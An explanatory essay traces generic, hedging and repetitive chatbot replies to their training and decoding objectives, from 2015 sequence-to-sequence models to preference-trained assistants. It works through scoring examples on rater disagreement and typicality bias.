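# Generic replies as a hedge under uncertainty, from neural chatbots to preference-trained assistants

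## Two generations of generic replies and the proposed common cause

A generic reply is an answer from a conversational AI system that would fit many prompts and so tells the reader little about any one of them. People have complained about such replies in two generations of systems. Around 2015, the first neural chatbots, trained on film subtitles and Twitter exchanges, fell back on "I don't know" for almost any question. Later assistants such as ChatGPT and its rivals know far more, yet users and researchers fault them for hedging, using stock phrases and giving nearly the same answer every time. The two kinds of system differ greatly in size and construction, but their generic replies may have a common cause. In both cases, developers may have optimized a score that fell when a reply was wrong but did not rise when it was informative.

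In *A Diversity-Promoting Objective Function for Neural Conversation Models*, Li, Galley and colleagues (2015) trained a chatbot on 20 million pairs of subtitle lines and asked it "How old are you?" Its top-ranked reply was "I don't know", followed by "I'm fine". Usable answers such as "Twenty-five" were also among its candidates but ranked much lower. "Twenty-five" had an average log-probability of −1.64, against −0.79 for "I don't know" (nearer zero means more probable).

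The second exchange comes from InstructGPT, OpenAI's forerunner of ChatGPT. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) asked it what happens if you fire a cannonball directly at a pumpkin at high speed. InstructGPT replied that there was "no way to accurately predict" the result, listed some unknowns, including what the pumpkin is made of, and closed with possible outcomes ranging from the pumpkin being knocked to the ground to its being obliterated. The pumpkin would very likely explode, as Ouyang and colleagues remark. GPT-3, the model they had built InstructGPT from, answered that a pumpkin is a strong magnet and would pull the cannonball in. The researchers picked the prompt to illustrate a fault, so it doesn't show how common the fault was. But where GPT-3 gave a specific, absurd answer, InstructGPT gave one that contained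 little anybody could mark wrong and hardly answered the question.

### Training and decoding an early chatbot

Most of the 2015 chatbots were sequence-to-sequence models, neural networks that read one stretch of text and produce another. The design had already done well in machine translation, and Vinyals and Le (2015) applied it to conversation in *A Neural Conversational Model*. They trained their general-purpose chatbot on 62 million sentences of film subtitles. The subtitle files did not mark who was speaking, so they treated each line as the reply to the line before it.

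In training, the network takes the first line as input and predicts the second line one word at a time. At each position it assigns a probability to every word in its vocabulary, and training adjusts the network to raise the probability of the word that actually came next. Multiplying the probabilities of the reply's words gives the probability of the whole reply, so this method, called likelihood training, teaches the model to give high probability to the replies people actually wrote. The objective does not measure what a reply accomplishes. Vinyals and Le acknowledged this in their abstract, where they wrote of "optimizing the wrong objective function". They pointed out that people talk to exchange information and reach longer-term goals, while their model learned only to predict the next step.

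Decoding is the step that turns a trained model's probabilities into a reply. Greedy decoding takes the most probable word at each position. Beam search keeps several partial replies (200 in the experiment of Li and colleagues) and returns the one with the best overall score. Both methods search for the mode, the single most probable reply. Sampling draws words at random according to their probabilities, so a reply with a probability of 1% turns up about once in a hundred tries.

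The choice of rule greatly affects what the user sees. Only 0.45% of the sentences in Li and colleagues' subtitle data contained "I don't know". A model that matched those data exactly and sampled its replies would produce the phrase occasionally, presumably more often after a question. Searching for the most probable reply can return the phrase nearly every time, as long as no single alternative is more probable.

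### From base model to assistant

A modern assistant also begins with likelihood training, on a far larger scale. This produces a base model, which only continues text. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) gives an example in which Meta's base model Llama 3.1 405B receives the words "The president of the united states in 2006 was". The model answers George W. Bush, then continues with executive orders, gambling law and a note about the calendar.

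Developers turn a base model into an assistant through post-training. The recipe from Ouyang and colleagues, which became standard, has three steps.

1. **Supervised fine-tuning.** Contractors wrote model answers, and the base model trained on about 13,000 prompts with such demonstrations. The score here is still likelihood, now on a small and carefully chosen set of texts.
2. **A reward model.** Contractors then ranked between four and nine replies to the same prompt, for some 33,000 prompts. A second network, the reward model, learned to give each reply a single number that predicts these rankings. The gap between two numbers stands for the odds that a rater prefers one reply to the other: no gap means a coin toss, and a gap of one point means that the higher-scoring reply wins about 73% of the time.
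3. **Reinforcement learning.** The fine-tuned model wrote replies to a further 31,000 prompts, the reward model scored them, and the training algorithm made high-scoring replies more probable.

A ranking doesn't record why a rater preferred a reply. The reply may have been more accurate, more polite or harder to catch out, but the reward model's target is the same in each case. Raters also disagree. Ouyang and colleagues' contractors agreed with each other about 73% of the time, and most comparisons had only one rater because of cost. Lambert calls the resulting signal "at best a proxy objective", a measurable score that developers optimize in place of what they want.

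Because the score is a proxy, developers restrain the optimization with a KL penalty, which grows as the model's probabilities move away from those it started with. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) write in *Direct Preference Optimization* that the penalty keeps the model among the kinds of text on which the reward model is accurate, and that it preserves variety, so that the model does not end up with one high-scoring answer. How much variety it preserves depends on its weight. In the ideal solution, each reply's starting probability is multiplied by the exponential of its reward divided by the penalty's weight. If two replies start out equally probable and one scores a single point higher, that reply ends up about 2.7 times as probable as the other with a weight of 1, and about 22,000 times as probable with a weight of 0.1. A mild preference among raters can therefore become a near-certainty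 in the output, even when the assistant samples its replies.

Rafailov and colleagues proposed a simpler method, direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains the assistant directly on the ranked pairs, without a separate reward model. It raises the probability of the preferred reply relative to the rejected one. The underlying objective, including the penalty, is the same.

Preference training is now one of several post-training methods. Lambert describes how, by 2026, leading developers run many rounds of it, add reinforcement learning on problems where a program can check the answer, and often merge several specialist models into the final one. A vague answer such as "a fairly large number" earns no credit when a program checks a sum. If the scoring of replies makes assistants generic, the pressure toward generic replies should therefore come from the stages where the score reflects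 approval.

### Five behaviours under one complaint

In everyday use, "generic" covers several faults, and an explanation of one may not apply to another. All the examples in the table except the last are replies to someone asking what year a certain bridge opened.

| Behaviour | What it is | Example | What it takes to notice it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abstention | Declining to answer | "I don't know." | One reply |
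| Uncertainty marker | Words that state doubt, however exact the claim | "I think it opened in 1847." | One reply |
| Vagueness | Less specificity than the prompt called for | "It opened in the nineteenth century." | One reply |
| Boilerplate | Stock phrasing or structure that recurs across prompts | "Great question! There are several factors to consider." | Replies to many prompts |
| Mode collapse | Nearly the same answer each time, though many good ones exist | The same joke about the bridge, ten times running | Many replies to one prompt |

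Specificity here means how many possibilities a reply rules out, so "1847" is more specific than "the nineteenth century". A reply can be specific and still express doubt. When Vinyals and Le asked their chatbot how many legs a cat has, it answered "four, i think". For a spider, it answered "three, i think". Both answers are exact and hedged, though the second is wrong. A reply can also be vague without expressing doubt. "Many factors shaped the outcome of the war" is stated with confidence but excludes almost nothing. InstructGPT's reply about the pumpkin had both faults, as it expressed doubt and then listed too wide a range of outcomes to be useful.

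*Neural Conversation Models and How to Rein Them in* (Galetzka, Beyer and Schlangen, 2023) offers a way to measure how generic a reply is. It compares the probability a model gives the reply after the actual conversation with the probability it gives the same reply after random other conversations. If the two are about equal, as with "I don't know", the reply is generic.

Many cases of mode collapse would pass it. Parikh (2026), in *The One-Word Census*, asked 105 language models to "pick a word", up to eight times each, and 46% of the answers were "serendipity". That is hardly a safe or common word, since it ranked 113th among the 122 different words the models gave when ordered by how often people use them. Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Hivemind*, asked 25 models for a metaphor about time, 50 times each. The replies fell into two visible groups, a large one around "time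 is a river" and a smaller one around "time is a weaver". These models sampled their replies, so the repetition cannot come from searching for the most likely reply, as the 2015 chatbots did.

*Language Models are Lazy Poets* (2026) says that preference-trained models in general can repeat themselves at scale while each output looks fresh to its reader, so a person who asks once would not notice. But repetition is not inevitable. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) counts a model as collapsed when its answers resemble one another more than the answers in a target population do, and by that standard some models are too varied.

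Boilerplate and mode collapse overlap but are different. When Jiang and colleagues requested a blurb for a range of iPhone cases, DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o both wrote "Elevate your iPhone with our", a phrase that would suit any product if the noun were changed. A model could open every product description that way and still vary the rest, or it could avoid all such phrases and tell the same very specific joke every time.

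### The claim and how to test it

The proposed common cause breaks down into three statements, each of which could be false while the others hold.

1. The early objective, likelihood training followed by a search for the most probable reply, favoured replies that fit everywhere.
2. The preference objective favours replies that few raters would fault.
3. Both happen because the score counts error and gives no credit for information.

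Gao, Galley and Li (2018) observe in *Neural Approaches to Conversational AI* that "I don't know" is a plausible reply to almost any question, and that the chatbots' objective measured how probable the reply was given the prompt, but not how well one could guess the prompt from the reply. Li, Monroe and colleagues (2016) give a rival account in *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Dialogue Generation*, attributing generic replies both to their fit with many contexts and to their high frequency in the training data. If frequency was the main cause, the problem was largely in the film scripts that made up that data.

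The obvious alternative to the second statement is that the hedging comes from the instructions raters receive. Ouyang and colleagues suspected that InstructGPT hedged partly because they had told their contractors to reward epistemic humility, and a developer can rewrite an instruction without changing the training objective.

The third statement is the boldest. It can be explained using the philosopher H. P. Grice's account of cooperative conversation, which Galetzka and colleagues use to sort chatbot failures. Grice held that speakers should say enough for the purpose at hand, and separately that they should not say what they believe false or lack evidence for. A score that enforced only the second rule would favour replies that say little. But likelihood measures resemblance to what people wrote, not truth, and a rater comparing two replies can choose the more informative one. Mode collapse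 is also a problem for the third statement. No answer to "pick a word" is an error, so avoiding errors cannot explain why the models settle on "serendipity".

Mathematics can show whether a generic reply would earn the best score under stated assumptions, but not whether real raters satisfy those assumptions or whether training gets close to the optimum. Experiments on the early chatbots give more direct evidence of a cause, because researchers can keep the trained model fixed and change only the rule that picks the reply, as Li, Galley and colleagues did. If "I don't know" then becomes rarer, the decoding score was at least part of the cause. If it becomes rarer only after researchers remove some instances of it from the training data, its frequency in that data is the better explanation.

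For assistants, the second statement gains support if raters penalise a wrong date more heavily than a missing one. If they reward confident detail even when it is false, preference training should make assistants bolder, and the statement is wrong as it stands. Comparing one model before and after each stage of post-training shows which stage introduces a behaviour. A change that appears with supervised fine-tuning, before any rater has compared two replies, needs an explanation other than the preference objective. Reports on deployed assistants can establish that a fault reaches the public, but they are weak evidence of its cause because companies change data, instructions and safety rules together.

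Researchers can test the third statement most directly by changing only the score, either by adding credit for information or by changing the penalty for a wrong answer relative to "I don't know". If replies stay as generic as before, the same complaint may still apply to both generations, but the proposed explanation would not connect them.

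## Theory: when a vague or common answer gets the best score

The proposed common cause assumes that developers scored replies for rarely being wrong, but "wrong" can mean more than one thing. If it means false, the safest policy is to say as little as possible. It can also mean different from what a person would have said, and a score that counts those differences favours the most common reply, even if that reply is false. Likelihood training uses neither score. It rewards a model for matching how often people give each reply, so a model that learned perfectly would be no more generic than the people it learned from.

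### Scoring replies for truth

Suppose someone asks a system what year a bridge opened, and the system has only inconclusive evidence about the date. It assigns a probability of 0.4 to 1847, 0.7 to the 1840s and 0.99 to the nineteenth century. The probability cannot fall as the claim gets broader, because a bridge that opened in 1847 also opened in the 1840s. If a true reply earns one point and a false reply loses one, the expected scores are −0.2 for the year, 0.4 for the decade and 0.98 for the century. The century has the highest expected score of the three, and an even vaguer reply, such as "it opened at some point", would score higher.

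A score that rewards information can measure it in bits, where one bit halves the number of possibilities. If the person asking already assumes the nineteenth century, there are 100 candidate years. Naming the century then adds 0 bits, naming the decade cuts 100 years to 10 and adds 3.32 bits, and naming the year adds 6.64 bits. Suppose a true reply earns one point plus *m* points per bit, while a false reply still loses one point. The expected score of a reply with *b* bits and probability *p* of being true is *p*(1 + *mb*) − (1 − *p*).

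| Reply | Probability | Bits | Score at *m* = 0 | Score at *m* = 0.5 | Score at *m* = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "1847" | 0.40 | 6.64 | −0.20 | 1.13 | **7.77** |
| "The 1840s" | 0.70 | 3.32 | 0.40 | **1.56** | 7.38 |
| "The nineteenth century" | 0.99 | 0 | **0.98** | 0.98 | 0.98 |

The best reply changes from naming the century to naming the decade when *m* passes about 0.25, and to naming the year when *m* passes about 1.8, even though the evidence about the bridge stays the same.

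The penalty for error matters too. At *m* = 3 the year scores only slightly higher than the decade, and raising the penalty for a false reply from one point to three makes the decade score higher again (6.78 against 6.57). A developer could therefore end up with a vague system either by giving no credit for information or by giving plenty of credit and punishing errors harshly, and could not tell which had happened from the replies alone.

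A score for truth alone explains vague answers more readily than it explains refusals to answer. Jiang, Liu and Van Durme (2025), whose *Conformal Linguistic Calibration* trains language models to make less specific claims when unsure, treat abstention as the limiting case of a vague claim, one that rules nothing out. But a grader has to decide how to score "I don't know". If it earns zero, as a blank answer would, it beats "1847" when *m* = 0 but loses to both broader replies.

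### Probability against content

Philosophers described this conflict long before chatbots existed. Adding a detail to a claim can never make it more probable. For example, "the bridge opened in 1847 and has iron arches" is true in fewer circumstances than "the bridge opened in 1847". Karl Popper made this point central to his philosophy of science. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Karl Popper* explains his view that a theory's informative content rises as its probability falls, and that science should prefer theories with high content because they are easier to test. A scientist who wanted only probable theories would do best with theories that have almost no content.

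Carnap and Bar-Hillel (1952), in *An Outline of a Theory of Semantic Information*, turned the idea into a measure. They imagined a census of three people that records only whether each is male or female and young or old, which gives 64 possible results. A sentence stating that one particular person is female rules out 32 of them. A sentence giving the sex and age of two people rules out 60. Carnap and Bar-Hillel defined a sentence's content as one minus its probability, so if all 64 results are equally likely, the content is 0.5 for the shorter sentence and about 0.94 for the longer one. They also defined a second measure, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Semantic Conceptions of Information* (2005) gives as the base-2 logarithm of one divided by the probability. By that measure, the shorter sentence carries 1 bit and the longer one 4 bits.

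The bridge example involves two different probabilities. The first is 1 in 100, because "1847" picks out one year in a hundred, and this gives the answer 6.64 bits regardless of the evidence for it. The second is 0.4, which describes how well the evidence supports that answer.

A statement can have high content and still be false. A contradiction has the maximum content because it rules out every possibility, and Carnap and Bar-Hillel accepted this result, remarking that a contradiction is "too informative to be true". The best answer under a score for content alone would therefore be as useless as the best answer under a score for truth alone. Any sensible score needs both, and someone has to decide how much of one to give up for the other.

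Isaac Levi treated that decision as a gamble in his 1967 book *Gambling with Truth*. *The value of truth and the value of information* (2006) describes his approach as decision theory with truth and information as the basic values. In *Good Guesses*, Dorst and Mandelkern (2021) reduce Levi's formula to a claim's probability minus *q* times the share of possibilities that the claim leaves open, where *q* runs from 0 to 1 and is what Levi called "boldness". In the bridge example, the century scores highest at low boldness, and the decade scores highest once *q* passes about 0.32. The year never scores highest, since even at full boldness it gets 0.39, against 0.60 for the decade.

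Dorst and Mandelkern propose a different formula and illustrate it with an applicant, Latif, who has offers from four law schools. Past records suggest a 38% chance that he picks Yale, 30% Harvard, 20% Stanford and 12% NYU. They multiply the probability of a guess by *J* raised to the power *Q*, where *Q* is the share of possible answers that the guess rules out and *J* is how much the guesser values information. When *J* is 1, information adds nothing to the score, and the best guess is that Latif will go to one of the four. The best guess becomes "Yale, Harvard or Stanford" once *J* passes 1.67, "Yale or Harvard" once it passes 2.80, and "Yale" once it passes 10.25.

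For the bridge, the decade scores better than the century under this formula once *J* passes about 1.5, but the year scores best only when *J* is above about 500. This is because Levi's measure and Dorst and Mandelkern's both count the share of possibilities ruled out. Moving from the century to the decade eliminates 90 of the 100 years, while moving from the decade to the year eliminates only nine more. Measured in bits, the two steps are equal. An instruction to "give credit for information" is therefore incomplete, since one reasonable measure can lead a system to name the year and another the decade.

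Dorst and Mandelkern argue that people's guesses only make sense if people accept a lower chance of being right in exchange for a more precise answer. "Yale" is a natural guess about Latif even though it is probably false, while "not Yale" sounds odd even though it has a 62% chance of being true. *Guessing as Compression* makes the same point with football, noting that "Some country will win the world cup" would be an excellent prediction if people cared only about being right. Dorst and Mandelkern rely on their own sense of which guesses are reasonable, so their argument is a reason to expect that people like precise answers, but it does not show that the people rating an assistant's replies reward them.

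### An image classifier that hedges

The same problem arises in image classification. *Hedging Your Bets* (Deng, Krause and colleagues, 2012) arranges labels in a hierarchy, so that a kangaroo is also a mammal, an animal and, at the top, an "entity". Any of these labels counts as correct for a photograph of a kangaroo, so a classifier can reach 100% accuracy by calling everything an entity.

To avoid this, Deng and colleagues rewarded each correct label by its information in bits and maximized the average reward while still meeting a chosen level of accuracy. Their algorithm adds a fixed number λ to each label's bits, multiplies the sum by the label's probability, and picks the label with the highest result. Specific labels often win when λ is small, because the bits then make a big difference to the reward. With a very large λ, all the labels have nearly the same reward, so the algorithm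 picks the most probable one, "entity". It searches for the λ that just meets the accuracy target.

The bridge score can be rearranged as *p*(2 + *mb*) − 1, which ranks replies in the same order as Deng and colleagues' formula when λ is 2/*m*. Demanding higher accuracy therefore has the same effect as giving less credit for information.

On a set of 1,000 image categories, a conventional classifier that always had to name a specific category was right 41.5% of the time. With a target of 90% accuracy, Deng and colleagues' classifier gave a specific category for 28% of images, an intermediate label such as "mammal" for 55%, and fell back on "entity" for the remaining 17%. This shows that a strict limit on errors does not by itself make a system give the same empty answer to everything. A specific label still scored higher, so the classifier gave one when it could. Dialogue is harder to score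 this way because there is no ready-made hierarchy of which replies are broader versions of others.

### Scoring replies for a match

In much of ordinary conversation, no single reply is correct. Suppose a friend asks "What are you up to tonight?" and 10% of people answer "not much". The other 90% are split evenly among a hundred specific replies, such as "making soup", so each of these is given by 0.9% of people. A system earns a point if its reply matches the person's actual reply.

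"Not much" scores 0.10 points on average and any specific reply scores 0.009, so the best policy is to say "not much" every time. The most common reply is generic even though nine people in ten say something specific. A system that samples from the same probabilities says "not much" only 10% of the time, as people do. But it matches the actual reply less than 2% of the time, compared with 10% for a system that always says "not much".

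The matching score does not depend on whether a reply is true. "Not much" could be false, and a score for truth would be higher for a weaker claim such as "something or other". "Not much" scores well because many people use the same words, and its vagueness does not help directly. If people spread this reply evenly over twelve wordings ("nothing really", "no plans" and so on), each wording would have a probability of about 0.008 and a specific reply would become the mode. The mode would also be specific if 30% of people were watching the same football match. A matching score makes a system vague only where people word their vague replies alike and divide their specific ones among many possibilities. Questions about someone's age may be like this, since the true answers are spread over dozens of numbers and "I don't know" is a single phrase.

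This weakens the idea that the same kind of score penalized error in both generations, because an early chatbot's "error" would be not giving the usual reply, whether or not that reply was true.

### What likelihood training rewards

Likelihood training scores the logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the person's actual reply, rather than giving a point for a match. This heavily penalizes ruling out things that people do say. In the evening-plans example, a model that copies the human probabilities exactly scores −4.47 on average (using natural logarithms). A model that raises "not much" to 50% and divides the rest evenly among the other replies scores −4.84. A model that puts all its probability on "not much" scores minus infinity, because it gives every other reply zero probability.

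Likelihood training gives the best score to a model whose probabilities match the human ones, so an optimal model would reproduce the full range of what people say after a given prompt. Generic output must therefore have some further cause. The most obvious one is searching for the single most probable reply, which Jiang and de Rijke (2018) list among the established diagnoses in *Why are Sequence-to-Sequence Models So Dull?* This search in effect replaces the likelihood score with the matching score, and sampling replies instead reverses that change.

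A model may also give generic replies because it cannot tell prompts apart. Suppose there are 100 equally common prompts. Each has its own fitting reply, which people give 50% of the time, and people answer "I don't know" to each prompt 5% of the time. A model that uses the prompt makes the fitting reply ten times as probable as "I don't know". A model that ignores the prompt can only learn the average over all 100. Each fitting reply then has a probability of 0.005, and "I don't know", still at 0.05, is ten times as probable as any of them.

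Real models would fall somewhere in between. Jiang and de Rijke note that the prompt's influence weakens as the reply gets longer. They also report an argument that attention, the mechanism that lets a network look back at its input, often concentrates on only parts of the prompt. Sampling would not fix this, because although "I don't know" would go back to 5% of replies, most of the others would answer some different prompt. Researchers can therefore use sampling to separate the two causes. If sampled replies are varied and relevant, the search caused the problem, and if they are varied but irrelevant, the model was making poor use of the prompt. Li and colleagues tried using mutual information, which favours replies that are more probable after this prompt than in general. That method also depends on the model having learned the difference.

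Jiang and de Rijke themselves suspected that generic replies came from over-confidence, meaning that the model's probabilities are too concentrated. They trained a chatbot and plotted its word probabilities as it replied to a remark. The top probability tended to rise from one word to the next, with or without attention, and one version began to repeat itself. They suggested penalising over-confidence during training but did not test whether this made replies more varied, so their explanation is a hypothesis supported by a few plots.

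Over-confidence still matters because it would weaken the protection that sampling gives. If a model squared the probabilities for the evening plans and rescaled them to add up to one, "not much" would rise from 10% of sampled replies to 55%.

### When the vague answer is the right one

A vague reply can be the best one available, and a good score must allow for that. How much detail a reply needs depends on the question, which is why Dorst and Mandelkern measure information relative to the question. "The nineteenth century" is a complete answer to someone who asks which century the bridge dates from. The detail needed also depends on what the person asking already knows. Carnap and Bar-Hillel defined the information a sentence adds to someone's existing knowledge, which is zero if the sentence follows from that knowledge. In the worked example, the century earned 0 bits only because the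 person asking took it for granted. Someone who believed the bridge was Roman would learn a lot from it.

Vague answers can also convey more correct information overall. When Deng and colleagues dropped the accuracy target and rewarded only bits of information, their classifier still chose broader labels for some images. Its accuracy was 70.5%, compared with 41.5% for the conventional classifier, and it gave slightly more correct information (42.3% of the maximum, against 41.5%). On images from categories that neither classifier had seen, the conventional classifier was always wrong because the right name was not among its options, while the hedging classifier often found the correct broader class.

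A specific answer can be useful even when it is slightly wrong. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a caterer preparing for an event that exactly 200 people will attend. "There will be 201 guests" is false and "there will be between 100 and 200" is true, but the false statement is more informative, and a caterer who relied on it would order about the right amount of food. The bridge score gives no credit for being close, so it counts 1846 as just as wrong as 1746. For dates and quantities, scoring replies as simply true or false overstates the case for vague answers.

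A reply in words can also give both levels of detail, as in "the 1840s, probably 1847", so the reader gets everything the system has to offer. Jiang, Liu and Van Durme object that readers cannot tell how much doubt a word like "likely" expresses, and they prefer a broader claim stated plainly. Their objection to uncertainty markers is fair, but the combined reply still includes the plain broader claim.

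The clearest sign of a bad scoring rule is a reply that stays vague when the evidence is good. Suppose the system becomes much surer of its date and gives 0.95 to 1847, 0.97 to the 1840s and 0.99 to the century. With no credit for information, the century still scores higher than the year, 0.98 to 0.90. If each bit of information earns just a tenth of a point, the year scores much higher. To blame the scoring rule for a vague reply, a researcher therefore has to show that the model could have given a better one. For InstructGPT and the pumpkin, that would mean showing that the model could have predicted the explosion, and GPT-3's answer about magnets gives little sign that it could.

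## Theory: what preference training rewards when raters differ or like the familiar

The scores in the bridge and evening-plans examples compared a reply with the facts or with what a person actually said. In preference training, people compare replies with each other and choose the better one. Mathematical work since 2023 suggests that this can favour generic replies, even though raters are free to choose informative ones and even if no rater likes a generic reply best. If raters want different things, a reply that all of them can accept may beat the replies that some of them want, which would make an assistant vague. If raters have a mild taste for familiar wording, training can magnify it into boilerplate and mode collapse. The training target can still be a single answer even with the KL penalty, which developers add partly to preserve variety.

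### Pooling raters who disagree

A reward model gives each reply one number, regardless of who is rating it. In *Distributional Preference Learning*, Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) proved that when raters disagree, the model ranks replies by Borda count, a voting rule that scores each reply by the average probability that a rater prefers it to another reply, with a tie counting as half a win.

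Suppose people ask an assistant what film to watch tonight, and the raters are split equally among horror, comedy and documentary fans. The assistant can name one horror film, one comedy or one documentary, or it can advise the user to "pick something well reviewed that suits your mood". Each group ranks the film in its own genre first, the advice second, and the other two films tied for last.

When raters compare the advice with the horror film, the comedy and documentary fans choose the advice, so it wins two-thirds of the time. The same holds against the other two films, which gives the advice a Borda count of 0.67. The horror film wins a third of its comparisons with the advice. It wins half of its comparisons with each of the other films, since each film's fans choose their own and the third group is indifferent. Its Borda count is the average of 0.33, 0.5 and 0.5, or 0.44. (Siththaranjan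 and colleagues' formula also compares each reply with itself, which changes the two scores to 0.625 and 0.458 but not their order.) The generic advice gets the highest score although nobody ranked it first.

The size of the gap matters once training begins. If the advice beats each film two-thirds of the time, its odds are two to one, which corresponds to a gap of 0.69 points in a reward model. If all four replies start at 25% and the KL penalty has a weight of 1, the advice rises to 40% and each film falls to 20%. With a weight of 0.1, the advice becomes 1,024 times as probable as any one film and makes up 99.7% of the output. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026) points out that the result depends on the starting model as well as on the Borda count. But the specific replies may lose out even when the advice has a low starting probability. If the advice started at 1%, it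 would still reach about 91% at the lower weight.

Whether this outcome is bad depends on how much people like the advice, which a ranking doesn't show. Suppose each rater gets a utility of 1 from their favourite film, 0.3 from the advice and 0 from anything else. The average utility is 0.33 for each film and 0.30 for the advice, so a system that maximized average utility would name a film. If the advice were worth 0.4 to everyone, it would also have the highest average utility, but the rankings would be the same. Siththaranjan and colleagues proved that no method can always recover average utility from comparisons alone, however many it has.

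They also tested the theory in a simulation with options numbered from 0 to 1. An option below 0.8 was always worth its own number. An option at 0.8 or above was worth either twice its number or nothing, with equal probability. These divisive options had the highest average value. But they won only 45% to 55% of their comparisons, while an option just below 0.8 won about 90%, so the Borda count ranked the divisive options lower. The learned scores closely followed the Borda count.

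Raters can also disagree because they were given different instructions. Siththaranjan and colleagues used a dataset from the AI company Anthropic in which raters judged half the comparisons by helpfulness and the other half by harmlessness. They tested reward models on pairs in which one reply was safe and the other complied with a jailbreak, a prompt designed to get round a model's safety training. A reward model trained only on the helpfulness half scored the unsafe reply higher in 52% of pairs, compared with 4% for one trained only on the harmlessness half and 25% for one trained on both. A cautious, general answer might do reasonably well under both instructions, but this experiment didn't test that.

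### When the compromise reply wins

Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues (2025) extended the result to DPO in *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences*, so the effect persists even without a separate reward model. In their example, one group of raters strongly prefers long summaries, another strongly prefers short ones, and a third slightly prefers medium ones. DPO ranks the medium summary first, even though the long and short summaries have higher average utility. They call this "mediocrity promotion".

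The effect in their example is very small, though. Their raters choose with some randomness, and with the utilities given, the medium summary wins only 50.3% of its comparisons with either alternative. Even with a penalty weight of 0.1, that would make it about 14% more probable than the others. In the film example, raters always choose the reply they prefer, so a group that mildly prefers the advice to a comedy votes for it every time. The compromise has a large advantage only if raters are consistent about their weak preferences as well as their strong ones.

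Shirali and colleagues also found the pattern in a Pew Research Center survey that asked 5,101 Americans how likely they were to consider an electric vehicle for their next purchase. They divided respondents into Republicans, Democrats and others. Borda count put the third of the four options first, although each group ranked it only second or third. Average utility favoured "not at all likely". The data are survey answers rather than an assistant's replies, and the utilities are estimates from a model of how people choose.

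The compromise stops winning if one group is large enough. In the film example, if the share of horror fans grows and the other two groups shrink equally, the advice's Borda count stays at 0.67 while the horror film's rises from 0.44. The horror film wins once horror fans make up more than 60% of raters. The same rule can therefore produce a bland compromise or the majority's specific taste, depending on how raters are divided. Borda count would be as consistent with a finding that assistants favour majority opinions as with a finding that they are vague.

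When 50% to 60% of raters prefer the horror film to every alternative, the advice still scores higher. *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (2026) cites a result that may narrow this range: preference training follows the majority on each pair if a single evaluator labels each comparison. The horror film would then win from 50%. Most of InstructGPT's comparisons had only one label. Siththaranjan and colleagues assume unlimited comparisons, so the reward model can learn how often raters choose each reply in a pair.

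They further assume that every pair is equally likely to be compared and that the reward model can assign any score to any reply. Shirali and colleagues show that the first assumption matters a lot, because the ranking can depend on which replies developers sample for comparison, even with unlimited data. Suppose horror fans make up 70% of raters. The horror film ranks first if all four replies appear equally often, but the advice ranks first if the comedy and the documentary make up more than about 73% of the sample, because the advice beats those two more reliably than the horror film does.

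Pooling does no harm in some cases. Siththaranjan and colleagues proved that the learned ranking matches average utility when the variation between raters is random and has the same pattern for every reply. If raters all want the right date for the bridge and occasionally misjudge a reply, pooling shouldn't make the assistant vague. But if some believe the date is 1847, others 1852 and others 1861, they might all accept "the mid-nineteenth century" as a second choice, and it would win for the same reason as the film advice. So the Borda result predicts vagueness mainly on questions where raters have different tastes or disagree about the facts.

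### A taste for familiar wording

When a model tells the same joke every time, *Verbalized Sampling* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) attributes this to typicality bias, raters' tendency to prefer familiar text. The paper draws on psychology research that found people like things more after repeated exposure and tend to judge text as more truthful when it is easy to process. Disagreement among raters can't explain the repetition, since the joke needn't be anyone's compromise.

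They treat the reward as the sum of two parts. The first, *u*, is how useful the reply really is. The second is α log *p*, where *p* is the reply's probability under the base model and α is the strength of the bias. They use this probability as a measure of how typical a reply is because a base model learns to predict a huge amount of human writing.

The KL penalty's ideal solution multiplies *p* by exp(reward/β), where β is the penalty's weight. The bias therefore contributes a factor of exp(α log *p* / β), which is the same as *p* raised to the power α/β. Combining this with the original *p* gives

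final probability ∝ *p*^(1 + α/β) × exp(*u*/β).

Any positive α makes the exponent greater than 1. Raising probabilities to such a power and rescaling them to sum to 1 makes the large ones larger and the small ones smaller. If several replies are equally useful, the last factor is the same for all of them, so only the exponent changes their relative probabilities.

Suppose a base model knows three equally good jokes about coffee and tells them 50%, 30% and 20% of the time.

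| Exponent | Example of α/β | Joke A | Joke B | Joke C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | No bias | 50.0% | 30.0% | 20.0% |
| 2 | α equal to β | 65.8% | 23.7% | 10.5% |
| 4 | α three times β | 86.6% | 11.2% | 2.2% |
| 7 | α six times β | 97.1% | 2.7% | 0.2% |

With an exponent of 7, someone who asked ten times would most likely hear joke A nine or ten times, even if no rater thought it was a better joke. The bias breaks ties, and a weak penalty magnifies its effect.

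To test whether raters have this bias, Zhang and colleagues used HelpSteer, a dataset in which people rated replies separately for correctness and overall helpfulness. They formed 6,874 pairs of replies to the same prompt with the same correctness rating, then checked whether the more typical reply received the higher helpfulness rating. The estimate of α was 0.57 when they measured typicality with the base version of Llama 3.1 405B and 0.65 with GLM 4.5, each with a standard error of about 0.07. A reply that was one standard deviation more typical than the other had 42% to 47% higher odds of being rated more helpful. When they used all 28,283 pairs and adjusted for correctness instead of matching on it, the estimates fell to 0.46 and 0.49.

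This is good evidence that typical replies get higher ratings, but weaker evidence that raters like them because they are typical. Two equally correct replies can still differ in clarity, organisation or completeness. Clear, well-organised text is probably also more predictable to a base model, so some of the apparent bias could be a reasonable preference for better writing. The same problem affects a second check, which used four preference datasets and five base models. The base model gave the preferred reply a higher probability in 52% to 62% of pairs, where chance would be 50%. In one dataset, GPT-4 judged the replies instead of a person.

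The estimate also doesn't match the formula, because *Verbalized Sampling* fits α to the average log-probability per token (a word or part of a word), while the formula uses the log-probability of the whole reply. For a 100-token reply, a weight of 0.57 on the average is equivalent to a weight of 0.0057 on the total. With β at 0.1, the exponent would then be 1.06 instead of the 6.7 obtained by inserting 0.57 directly. For a ten-token joke, it would be about 1.6. The test supports the direction of the effect, but it doesn't establish that the effect is strong enough to cause the repetition people see in assistants.

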